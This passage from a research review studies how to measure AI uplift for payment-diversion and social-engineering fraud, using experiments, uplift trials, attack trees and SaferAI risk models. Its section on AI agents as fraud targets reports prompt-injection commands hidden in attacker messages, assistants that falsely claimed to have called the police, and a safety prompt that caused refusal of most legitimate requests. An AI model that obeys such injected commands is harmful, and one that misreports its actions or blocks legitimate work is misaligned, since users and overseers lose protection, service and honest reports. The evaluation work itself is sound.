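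The deferrals are the closest these experiments come to an independent check. These 48 people, a fifth of the participants, offered to pass the caller to a colleague or asked for an email to the company's general address, and the program then hung up. Figueiredo and colleagues count all of them as failed attacks, but a persistent fraudster would have sent the email. The participants had in effect invited the caller to change channel, and nobody knows how many would have given in on another channel.

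### How calls move between tactics

Lee and colleagues labelled 5,645 synthetic Chinese calls. About 5% of the calls that included information gathering went on to a demand for money, compared with 17% of the calls that did not. Much of this difference reflects the type of fraud, since fake kidnappers go straight to the ransom while phishing callers want account details. Demands for money came on average at the scammer's fourth turn, about two thirds of the way through the call.

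The 5% comes from single calls, so it would be wrong to use it in an attack tree as the chance of moving from one stage to the next. A fraudster who has obtained bank details can use them after hanging up, or call again the next day. The labels also record what the scammer said, so "financial exploitation" means the scammer asked for money, whether or not the victim would have paid.

In Lee and colleagues' forecasts, a simple Markov model that used only the current tactic did not predict a higher chance of a coming money demand after the scammer had gathered information. A model that used the words and the whole sequence of tactics did. An evaluator who models a long conversation as a Markov chain should therefore define states that include what has already happened. The labels should be treated with some caution because two AI labellers agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.94, where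 1 is perfect), but their agreement with two human labellers was only between 0.51 and 0.66.

### Moving a target to another channel

Switching channels is part of the conversation stage, but an evaluator can measure it separately on the branches where it happens. A switch succeeds if the target continues on the new channel without completing an independent check, which means reaching the real person through contact details the fraudster did not supply. If a finance director phones the real chief executive at the office before joining the video meeting, the switch counts as a failure even though he joined. If he declines the meeting but pays anyway, the fraud has succeeded by a different branch.

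To measure this, the evaluator has to give volunteers a real way to check, such as a staff directory with a working number, and record whether they use it. Some of the requests to switch channels should be genuine. Otherwise a volunteer who refuses every video call will look perfectly secure, even though no company could operate if its staff did that.

Each new channel lets the target check for inconsistencies, such as a voice on the phone that doesn't fit the age and manner of the person who wrote the messages, or a caller who doesn't know the same facts about the deal. A mismatch can expose the fraud, but a consistent call can strengthen it, because the target may treat the call as confirmation of the email when the same people are behind both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of targets accept false bank details by email alone. If adding a phone call makes 10% of targets notice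 a mismatch and stop, but raises acceptance among the rest to 40%, then 36% accept overall. If 30% notice a mismatch and acceptance among the rest is still 40%, only 28% accept, which is fewer than by email alone.

AI could make a difference here, since one system could keep the same record of the story for every channel. But volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment forgave a partner who forgot their name, so consistency may matter less than it seems, at least among people who already like each other.

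No published experiment seems to have followed people through an actual switch between channels and recorded whether they checked. Gressel and colleagues' insiders said that workers push promising targets towards encrypted apps and that short video calls with a swapped face are routine. But the researchers barred contact outside WhatsApp to protect the volunteers. Omer and Pöhn (2026), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, compared types of attack in a laboratory and found targeted phishing the most effective for appeals to authority, trust and greed. They treated each channel separately, so their results don't cover moves between channels.

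The closest evidence comes from *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (2025), which studied an attacker assisted by AI and augmented reality. Afterwards, 85% of participants said they would answer a phone call, 92% were open to text messages and 93% would accept a friend request. These are stated intentions, and willingness to answer a call is weak evidence that someone would abandon a verification check.

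Whether people check a call also depends on whether they suspect it. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports that many focus group participants said they would contact a family member directly about a suspicious call. That protects them only from calls that seem suspicious. A study of channel switching should record what volunteers suspected as well as what they did, because the defence against a system that prevents suspicion is different from the defence against one that talks people out of checking.

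### Approval, verification and recall

The payment stages are harder to test because the outcome depends on a company's rules as well as one person's judgement. *An application of cyberpsychology in business email compromise* (2020) describes a fraud against the company Unatrac in 2018. Intruders obtained the chief financial officer's email password and used his account to send the finance department fake invoices and instructions to pay. They also changed his mailbox settings to intercept the finance team's messages, marking them as read and moving them to other folders. The department made 15 payments totalling $11 million.

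A rule requiring the finance chief to approve each payment would not have helped, because the approvals appeared to come from him. In a simulated payment task, the evaluator should therefore record both whether a second person approved and what that person looked at. As with the call back, the evaluator should test approval only on payments that the first clerk has accepted.

The same simulated task can cover verification with the supplier. Whether funds can be recalled depends mainly on how soon the victim notices and how far the money has moved by then. A laboratory experiment can't reproduce the banks' part in a recall, but it can measure how long people take to notice and report a fraudulent payment.

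That delay is one way AI could affect the last stage without touching a bank account. In an invented example, 40% of victims report within a day, when banks can stop 70% of the money, and the rest report later, when banks can stop 10%. The fraudster keeps 66% of the money on average. If reassuring messages after the payment cut the share of early reports to 20%, the fraudster keeps 78%. None of the experiments described here measured what happens after a target complies, so an evaluator has no real numbers for this calculation.

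### Safe substitutes for a real loss

Testing payment fraud on staff who don't know about the test is difficult even when nobody loses money. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a long experiment at a large company that was meant to include a simulated email from a chief executive, but this part was cancelled after it caused confusion among employees.

Role-play with consent avoids this. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), participants imagined working for a virtual reality club. They answered its emails, entered budget figures for an event in a table and reported anything suspicious. The design suits payment fraud because looking for deception is only a small part of the work. An evaluator could combine it with a simulated payment system and ask finance staff to process supplier changes under their own employer's rules.

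If five of twenty requests are false, volunteers soon start looking for the next one, whereas a real clerk may go months without seeing any. Giving each person only one false request is more realistic but makes the study more expensive. Pay can supply some of the missing pressure, for instance through a bonus for finishing on time that is reduced for anyone who sends a payment to the wrong account.

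Even a careful role-play may not match behaviour at work. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) shows one way to check. It reports a role-playing study with 425 people, which compared many conditions, followed by a narrower test with 488 people in a real setting. For payment fraud, the second test could use staff who had agreed months earlier to unannounced exercises. It could stop at a harmless step, such as changing a supplier's phone number in a dummy record, and measure whether staff call the supplier first. If role-players and real staff call at similar rates, the role-play results for payment itself become more believable.

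Another safe method is to have people watch a fraud instead of taking part in it. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) showed participants a video of a simulated phone scam and asked them questions at each stage. This can show where viewers become suspicious, but they are under no pressure from the caller and have nothing to decide.

### AI agents as targets

Software may soon approve payments in place of a person. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as personal assistants with access to simulated payment, messaging and work applications. Another model, GPT-5.4, acted as the attacker. It could only send messages, and had to persuade the assistant to transfer money or reveal sensitive information. The researchers wrote 320 tasks with advice from anti-fraud specialists, half for a Chinese setting and half for an English one. The next table shows results for five of the models on the Chinese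 tasks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Suspicious claims the agent checked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 13.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 9.9% |

On average, the 11 models checked about 14.5% of the claims they could have verified. GPT-6 was the hardest to deceive but checked less than average, so its resistance seems to come from general caution. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most and still lost three quarters of the time.

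With an added safety instruction, only 0.6% of the attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, but the model also refused 55% of legitimate requests in a separate test. When the attacker's messages contained hidden commands aimed at the model, the success rate rose back to 45%. Some assistants also falsely claimed to have taken precautions, such as calling the police. An evaluator should therefore score the log of actions rather than the agent's account of them.

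Attacks succeeded much more often at the difficulty level where the assistant could not check the attacker's claims. He and colleagues conclude that access to verification is the main defence. But at the same level the attacker also knew far more about the user, including past transactions and medical records, so the test can't separate the two causes. Checking can also backfire when the fraudster controls the channel. At the highest level, accomplices answered the assistant's enquiries and confirmed the false story, and some agents then went ahead with more confidence than before.

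The researchers also had models design attacks from only a topic and a difficulty level. The best of these succeeded 31.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, compared with 84.3% for the human designs. The models' plans involved requesting unrealistic sums too early and citing nonexistent facts. Planning may therefore still have been a weak point for the models, although the human designers spent about an hour on each task and had expert help.

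### Why simulated victims cannot replace people

The choice of model would largely determine the result if an evaluator used models like these in place of the accounts clerk, which would cost little and harm nobody. In the SEA results, the same attacker succeeds against 17% or 84% of simulated victims, depending on which model plays them. The effect of language also depends on the model. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1% on the Chinese tasks to 43.1% on the English ones, while against Gemini 3.1 it fell from 52.5% to 38.8%. Human victims may differ between countries too, but there is no reason to expect them to differ in the same way as the models.

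Simulated staff also behave oddly over longer periods. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, had models imitate the email traffic of real organisations, including 149 people at the energy company Enron. Without real messages, the simulated staff gradually stopped writing to one another. When the researchers fed in real messages from 10% of the staff to keep the exchange going, the others wrote too much, probably because developers train models to be helpful. If a simulated clerk answered every email, evaluators would overestimate a fraudster's chances at the contact stage. They would miss the effect of a long conversation if the clerk stopped replying after a week.

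Simulated victims are still useful for rehearsal. They can show that an attacking model refuses, loses track of its story or breaks character, before the evaluator spends money on volunteers. Tests with simulated victims might also rank attacking models correctly even if every success rate is wrong. The evaluator can check this by testing two or three of the same models on a small group of volunteers and comparing the rankings.

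### The late leaves without a good measurement

Only indirect evidence is available for the confirmation step in payment diversion. The 33% of strongly warned role-players who disclosed a secret is close to the 30% assumed for confirmation in the tree, but this is a coincidence, because revealing an invented password is a different act from accepting a supplier's new bank details, and companies have different rules for each.

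Neither approval nor a change of channel has a measured success rate, with or without AI. For moving the money, bank and police records give rough totals for what victims recover, but they don't show how a model might delay a report or help a fraudster recruit people to lend their accounts.

Filling these gaps with the nearest published number can greatly change the result. If an evaluator multiplied the 30% for confirmation by the app experiment's ratio of 46% to 18%, it would become about 77%, and the whole campaign's chance of success would rise from 1.7% to 4.3%. That increase would be based on 14 installations of two different apps by people whom nobody had asked for money.

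## Comparing people with and without AI on staged tasks

The experiments on emails, messages and calls measured how targets react, not how much further a would-be fraudster gets with an AI system than without one. The direct way to measure that is to give the system to some people and not to others, set everyone the same work, and compare the results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues call this a human uplift study in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). They interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such studies, which had a median of 110 participants. Biology was the most common subject.

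### Designing the comparison

Researchers should assign access to AI at random, because people who choose to use it may be more skilled or motivated than people who don't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a hacking contest in which about 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. But the teams chose whether to enter with an agent, so part of the gap may come from differences in skill or motivation.

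The control group should have whatever the attacker would otherwise use. In most studies that means the ordinary internet with AI blocked, which takes some effort now that search engines use AI to answer questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in its control group still reported using AI occasionally. A control group with no AI also represents fewer real criminals every year. Comparison with such a group measures what AI adds in total. To measure what a new model adds for a fraudster who already uses last year's, the study needs a group with the older model.

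Researchers usually analyse novices and experts separately, because a model that teaches a beginner the basics may only slow an expert down. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for most of these fields it set both a minimum and a maximum level of education so that readers know who counted as a non-expert. A fraud study might exclude anyone who has worked in accounts or telephone sales from its novice group. Skill with AI also varies, and Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of AI training before assigning the groups.

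The time limit affects how to interpret a difference in success rates between people with and without AI. If participants have one hour, a model that only saves time will raise the success rate, but if they have a week, the group without AI might catch up. Fraudsters can often take weeks over a target, so a study should record how long participants take as well as whether they succeed.

The researchers should also fix the main outcome and the analysis before they see any results, because a staged task offers many outcomes to choose from. If AI makes no difference at any of six stages, and each stage has an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims and keeping to one version of the model.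 Hong and colleagues instead added new models as developers released them, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the end of their study, so their result reflects a changing mix of models.

Finally, the researchers have to decide whether to test a model with safeguards, one without, or both. Testing both lets them estimate how much the safeguards reduce the help the model gives participants.

### Trials of hacking skill

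*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early study of this kind, which Meta ran on its Llama 3 405B model. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. Each spent an hour on a simulated attack without AI, then an hour on a different one of similar difficulty with the model's help. The attacks had four phases: mapping the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it and gaining higher privileges.

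The novices completed 22% more phases with the model and the experts 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished all the phases of either attack. Everyone worked without AI first, so the novices may have improved through practice. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also mention that some AI sessions overran into people's meetings, which would have reduced the number of phases completed with AI. Starting half the participants with the model would have balanced out the effect of practice. Llama 3 is now far behind the best models, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

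*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial, which the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three attacks from start to finish, and half of the participants had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

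Most of the differences were not statistically significant. If the two skill levels had equal numbers, each comparison involved about 39 people with AI and 39 without, which is too few to detect an 18-point difference reliably. Novices benefited most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the model gave novices enough basic knowledge or motivation to keep going but did less to improve their work at every step. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on, and probably understates how much unrestricted versions would have helped.

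The result went out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had eight hours and a chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues ran the agent themselves, using simple prompts and intervening a little when a process hung, so they did not measure how novices would do with it. But the user's skill matters much less when the agent does nearly all the work. They also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target, so an evaluator should reset the system between runs.

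*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one of its two researchers, a beginner, as she used an AI agent on hacking challenges. It compared her results with a survey of 29 people who had tried the same challenges. The study describes how a beginner learns with an agent, but it can't estimate uplift because it followed only one person and had no random assignment.

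No published controlled study seems to compare people carrying out a fraud with and without AI. UK AISI tested models on fraud using scripted prompts instead of human users, and Meta's phishing test used a language model as the victim. The WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues compared an AI system with a person working alone, so it measured replacement rather than assistance. Unpublished fraud trials may exist, since Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers who did not expect to publish three of their 16 studies.

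### Lessons from biology

Hong and colleagues ran the most informative trial of a long staged task. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus, with safe substitutes for anything dangerous. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

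A researcher who looked only at those nine people would have learned almost nothing about the other 144. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than the control group got that far. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps within a task follow one another and an early lead tends to persist. Their statistical model estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

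The trial was too small because the core tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Researchers planning a fraud study could easily make the same mistake, because nobody has measured baseline success rates for most stages of a fraud campaign. A pilot study would help, though Hong and colleagues ran one and still overestimated the success rates.

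AI gave much more help on biology tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Researching a company and preparing documents are more like these computer tasks than like growing cells. Persuading a clerk is different from both, because the clerk can become suspicious and there is no answer key. It would be a mistake to apply either result to a fraud tree.

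Gupta and colleagues had experts grade written attack plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. The experts rated the accuracy, completeness and likely success of each element, such as obtaining resources or avoiding detection, and then judged the plan as a whole. Grading the elements shows where a model helps, while the overall judgement can reveal that good parts don't fit together. A fraud plan, for example, might pair a strong file on one supplier with a convincing invoice from another. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success are opinions.

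The same paper distinguishes *generative uplift*, help with making a plan from scratch, from *revisionist uplift*, help with improving an existing one. The distinction is useful for fraud because an established group already has pretexts that work and mainly wants better ones. To measure revisionist uplift, Gupta and colleagues had people plan without AI on one day and revise with it the next. Nobody revised without AI, so the results can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second day's work. A control group that revised its plans without AI would fix this.

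### When people fail early

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue for measuring success at several points along a procedure. Their pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory had only ten participants, and its results show how quickly the data can run out:

| First attempt | Passed, internet only | Passed, internet and AI |
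|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Day 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Day 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |

Both groups had a 100% success rate on the third day, but the control group's rate was based on one person. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In a fraud study, a participant who produced a useless file on the target would receive a standard file and continue to the next segment.

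If failures stand, the success rate at a later stage is the probability of passing it among people who passed the earlier stages with their own work. When everyone is given standard inputs, the rate is the probability that a member of the whole group would pass the stage with that input. An attack tree needs the first probability for its leaves, but it is a poor way to compare the two groups, because the people who reach a later stage with AI may differ from those who reach it without AI.

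Suppose each group has 50 strong and 50 weak participants. Without AI, 80% of the strong and 20% of the weak pass stage one. AI raises the weak participants' pass rate to 60% and doesn't help the strong. AI doesn't help anyone at stage two, where 60% of the strong and 20% of the weak pass.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pass stage one | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Pass stage two, if failures stand | 26 of 50 (52%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
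| Pass stage two, if everyone gets a standard input | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Pass both stages, if failures stand | 26% | 30% |
| Product of stage one and the standard-input rate | 20% | 28% |

If failures stand, AI appears to make people worse at stage two, when it has only brought more weak participants that far. Standard inputs correctly show no effect at that stage. However, an evaluator who multiplied the standard-input rates would conclude that AI raises success in the whole task by 40%, when the true increase is about 15%. Hong and colleagues allowed for this kind of link between stages when planning their trial. They assumed that people who succeeded at one core task were more likely to succeed at another, which gave an expected rate of 18.8%. If the three tasks had been independent, the same success rates for each task would have given 13.0%.

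A study can get both probabilities by having everyone attempt stage one, recording who passed, and then giving everyone the same standard input for stage two. In the example, the stage-two pass rate would be 40% for each whole group, and 52% and 43% for those who had passed stage one. The 52% and 43% could still differ from the rates in a real campaign, where people continue from their own work. To measure that difference, the researchers could randomly select some of the participants who passed stage one to use their own output in stage two.

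Hong and colleagues combined the two approaches. They supplied the DNA needed to produce the virus, so participants who had failed to assemble DNA in an earlier task could still attempt this one. However, they had to succeed at growing cells first. Participants could also choose which of the available tasks to work on. The researchers warn that they therefore can't cleanly separate AI's effect on a single task from the effects of who attempted it and when.

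Participants should also all get the same help. At Los Alamos, experts gave individual advice to people who got stuck, and Romero-Severson and colleagues caution that this is partly why the success rates are unreliable. They also argue that formal statistical tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure, and that researchers should aim for detailed description instead. This is sensible for a ten-person pilot, and watching people work may be the best way to discover where a model helps. But description can't supply the probabilities that an attack tree needs.

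### A payment-diversion trial without victims

A safe trial of payment diversion would need volunteers to play the fraudster ("operators") and others to play the accounts staff of fictional companies ("clerks"). Researchers would randomly assign operators, with novices and experienced operators assigned separately, to ordinary internet tools without AI, a model with its safeguards, or an unrestricted model. The experienced operators could be professionals whom companies hire to test their staff with simulated fraud.

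All messages, calls and payments stay on a closed system. The clerks handle mostly genuine requests, and they give consent and are debriefed as in the simulated office tasks described earlier. The tasks could teach the operators to commit fraud, so the researchers should screen them, keep the materials they produce, and publish success rates without the messages.

Operators begin by researching a fictional company and preparing a pretext, which the researchers score. Every operator then receives the same file and documents. The main outcome is whether a clerk accepts the new bank details without having reached the real supplier, because confirmation with the supplier was the most promising bottleneck in the payment-diversion tree. If the clerk accepts them, the trial ends with a simulated approval by a second clerk.

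The tree's confirmation rate applies only to people who have responded to a first message, who are probably more trusting than average. The researchers can therefore send every clerk the same opening message, then randomly assign an operator to each clerk who responds. This keeps the comparison fair and provides the conditional probability required for the tree, at least on the target's side.

Suppose the tree's 30% is right for operators without AI, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 45%. By the usual statistical standards, they need about 163 conversations per group. That assumes every conversation is independent. If each operator handles five clerks, some operators will be consistently better than others, and the conversations carry less information. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between conversations by the same operator, the number has to increase by a factor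 of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4,

to about 228. Each group then needs 46 operators and 230 responding clerks. At the stricter 0.5% threshold, it needs 78 operators and 390 clerks. These figures are for one skill level, so testing novices and experts separately would double them.

If 25% of clerks reply to the opening message, as the tree assumes for a look-alike sender, the researchers have to recruit about 920 clerks to get 230 replies. The reply rate may well be higher among volunteers who know they are expected to answer email. The researchers could save money by telling every clerk to imagine having already replied, but they would then be measuring acceptance among all clerks, not just those who would reply, and that rate is probably lower.

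The trial would need far more attempts if failing a stage ended the attempt. Using the tree's figures, only 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 18% of attempts would reach the confirmation stage, so each group would need about 1,280 attempts from the beginning to produce 230 conversations. The fictional companies, standard files and scoring rules can be reused, so repeating the trial with a newer model would mainly require new volunteers.

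## Combining stage results into an estimate of campaign risk

A trial like this would give success rates for one or two stages, with and without AI. Anyone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what those rates mean for the number of thefts and the money lost. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI calculate harm from four quantities:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × loss per success.

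The probability of success is itself a product, with one factor for each step *s*:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the chance that an attacker who has completed step one also completes step two. The payment-diversion tree works the same way, but gives only the probability of success. If 100 groups (an invented number) each try to defraud 10 companies a year, succeed 1.7% of the time and take $100,000 per theft, the expected harm is about $1.7 million a year.

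Nobody knows how many groups commit this kind of fraud, so any estimate of harm in dollars is unreliable. The ratio of harm with AI to harm without it is easier to estimate, because quantities that AI leaves unchanged cancel out. If AI affects only the probability of success, an evaluator can calculate the ratio without knowing the number of groups or the average loss.

An average loss can also hide rare, very large thefts. If 99 thefts take $50,000 each and one takes about $5 million, the average is about $100,000, but about half of the total loss comes from that one theft. Murray and colleagues think that modelling these extreme losses separately would improve their estimates. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

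### The payment-diversion tree with AI assistance

Suppose an AI system improves the first four steps of the tree and does not affect the last two. It raises the success rate of the look-alike sender from 0.25 to 0.50 and leaves the compromised mailbox at 0.10, so the chance of making contact becomes 1 − 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55. The values with AI are invented, as are the baseline values.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
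|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| Pretext | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Contact | 0.325 | 0.55 | 1.69 |
| Confirmation | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Approval | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Movement | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Whole campaign | 1.7% | 5.5% | 3.3 |

No step improves by more than 70%, but the whole campaign's chance of success more than triples. Murray and colleagues calculate each step's share of such a rise by taking the logarithm of each step's improvement ratio, which turns the product into a sum. By this method, contact accounts for 44% of the rise, confirmation for 34%, pretext for 14% and research for 7%.

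SaferAI's summary for general readers, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, uses logarithms in a different way to find bottlenecks. It takes the negative logarithm of each step's probability and divides it by the total for all steps, so a step where attackers often fail gets a large share. In the tree without AI, confirmation has the largest share (29%), just ahead of contact (28%), and approval has 22%. With AI, approval has the largest share (32%), although its probability is unchanged. SaferAI found a similar switch in its model of ransomware attacks on small companies. Without AI, gaining higher privileges on a computer was a bigger obstacle than moving to other computers on the network, but with the AI of late 2025 the order reversed.

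AI may also let a group make more attempts. If attempts rise from 10 to 50 a year and each has a 5.5% chance of success, the group can expect 2.8 thefts a year instead of 0.17, about 16 times as many. But it would have to receive about 4.6 payments a year instead of 0.28. If its bank accounts can receive only two a year, thefts rise about sevenfold.

Defences change the ratio too. Suppose every company phones the supplier on a known number, and this holds the chance of passing confirmation at 0.03 with or without AI. AI then raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.17% to 0.37%, a factor of about 2.2, because it can improve only the steps before confirmation. The phone call also reduces the chance of success more for an attacker with AI, by a factor of 15 instead of 10.

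The result changes if staff skip the call more often when a request is convincing. Suppose the call stops 90% of otherwise successful frauds without AI but only 60% with AI. The probability of confirmation with AI is then 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, and the campaign succeeds 2.2% of the time, 13 times as often as without AI. The defence prevents more than half of the AI-assisted thefts but makes the uplift ratio much larger. An uplift ratio is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the defences it assumes.

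### When the steps are correlated

As with the careless and careful companies described earlier, multiplying average success rates underestimates the risk when the same firms are weak at several steps. The gap is wider if firms differ more. Suppose half of all firms are strict, with a 0.05 chance of accepting false bank details and a 0.10 chance of then approving the payment. The other half are lax, with chances of 0.55 and 0.70. The averages are 0.30 and 0.40, as in the baseline, and their product is 0.12. The true probability of passing both steps is

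0.5 × (0.05 × 0.10) + 0.5 × (0.55 × 0.70) = 0.195.

The probability of the whole campaign is therefore 2.7% instead of 1.7%. The missing 0.075 is the covariance of the two rates, which measures how much they rise and fall together.

A small Bayesian network can represent this. One node records whether the firm is strict or lax, and arrows run from it to the nodes for confirmation and approval. Before the attack, the chance that the firm is lax is 50%. Once a clerk accepts the false details, it rises to 0.275 / 0.30 = 92%. The chance of approval is then 0.92 × 0.70 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.65. Multiplying this by the 0.30 chance that a clerk accepts the details gives the correct 0.195.

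The correlation also affects how much a given uplift matters. Suppose AI raises the average confirmation rate in a trial from 0.30 to 0.45. If the whole improvement came from lax firms, their rate would rise to 0.85, and the chance of passing both steps would rise from 0.195 to 0.30, an increase of 54%. If it all came from strict firms, their rate would rise to 0.35, but the chance of passing both steps would rise only to 0.21, an increase of 8%, because their second check would stop most of the additional frauds. Researchers could not distinguish these cases from the average alone, so they should record what kind of firm each volunteer's instructions describe.

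### SaferAI's nine risk models

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues published nine models that apply the risk formula to cyberattacks. The attackers range from an amateur committing invoice fraud to a leading state's espionage unit. Other models cover ransomware and sabotage of power networks. Each model has a baseline that assumes no useful AI and draws on crime data, case studies and a security expert's review. The researchers then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had unrestricted access to AI of a given ability.

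For one model, on ransomware against small companies, the researchers asked security experts for estimates. They approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. The experts gave a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence for each quantity, discussed their reasoning in a workshop, and then answered again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight models, including the one on fraud, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

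AI ability was measured by the score on one of two hacking benchmarks, which were chosen from more than 20. Cybench consists of security puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws in software. An estimator would judge, for example, how likely a particular attacker was to complete a particular step with an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

Converting a test result into that form involves a lot of approximation. The researchers ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty with AI help. The best system they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, and those ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three much harder tasks.

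A Bayesian network then links the benchmark score to each step of the attack and to the other quantities in the formula. The researchers combined these using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the results. Using one expert per run avoids mixing a pessimist's answers with an optimist's.

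Mixing them would make the final range too narrow. In the payment-diversion tree, suppose the range for each of the last four steps runs from two thirds of the best estimate to one and a half times that estimate. If the four errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and a comparable range for the whole campaign is about 0.75% to 3.8%. If all four are too high or too low together, the range is 0.33% to 8.5%.

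#### Results for invoice fraud

The amateur in SaferAI's invoice-fraud model has a few days and up to $1,000 to spend, and targets small or medium-sized companies and regional banks. One historical example is a man who diverted $470,000 by posing as an employee of a construction company.

Of the nine scenarios, this one had the largest rise in total harm with the AI of late 2025. The probability of success increased, and the rise in the number of attacks was one of the two largest. The simulated experts gave as reasons AI's ability to write personalised emails and its ability to collect information about targets. The click experiments support the second reason better than the first.

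The ranking is weak evidence, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They compared simulated and human experts only on the ransomware model. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total harm, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. If the same bias affects the fraud model, its result is too low, but nobody has asked human experts to check.

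The simulated experts also introduced an error that has nothing to do with AI's abilities. For quantities with no upper limit, the model calculates the average from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose a quantity's baseline is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 100, which gives an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but gives a range of 5 to 20, the average falls to 10.8. The estimate has dropped by more than half, although the expert expects no change. Murray and colleagues think this effect partly explains why AI appeared to reduce harm in two of the nine scenarios.

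#### Hacking scores as a substitute for persuasion

Murray and colleagues had no benchmark for social engineering, so they used hacking scores as a proxy for the ability to write messages that a stranger would believe. They assumed that the scores still give some indication of this ability, and they list this among the limitations they want to fix.

The human experts ran into the same problem with ransomware, where the last step is getting the victim to pay. They disagreed more about this step than about most others, and many found it hard to draw any conclusion from a hacking score. Some pointed out that earlier models tended to be good or bad at everything, so a model that coded well usually negotiated well too. Developers now train models more specifically on technical problems, which may improve their coding without making them more persuasive.

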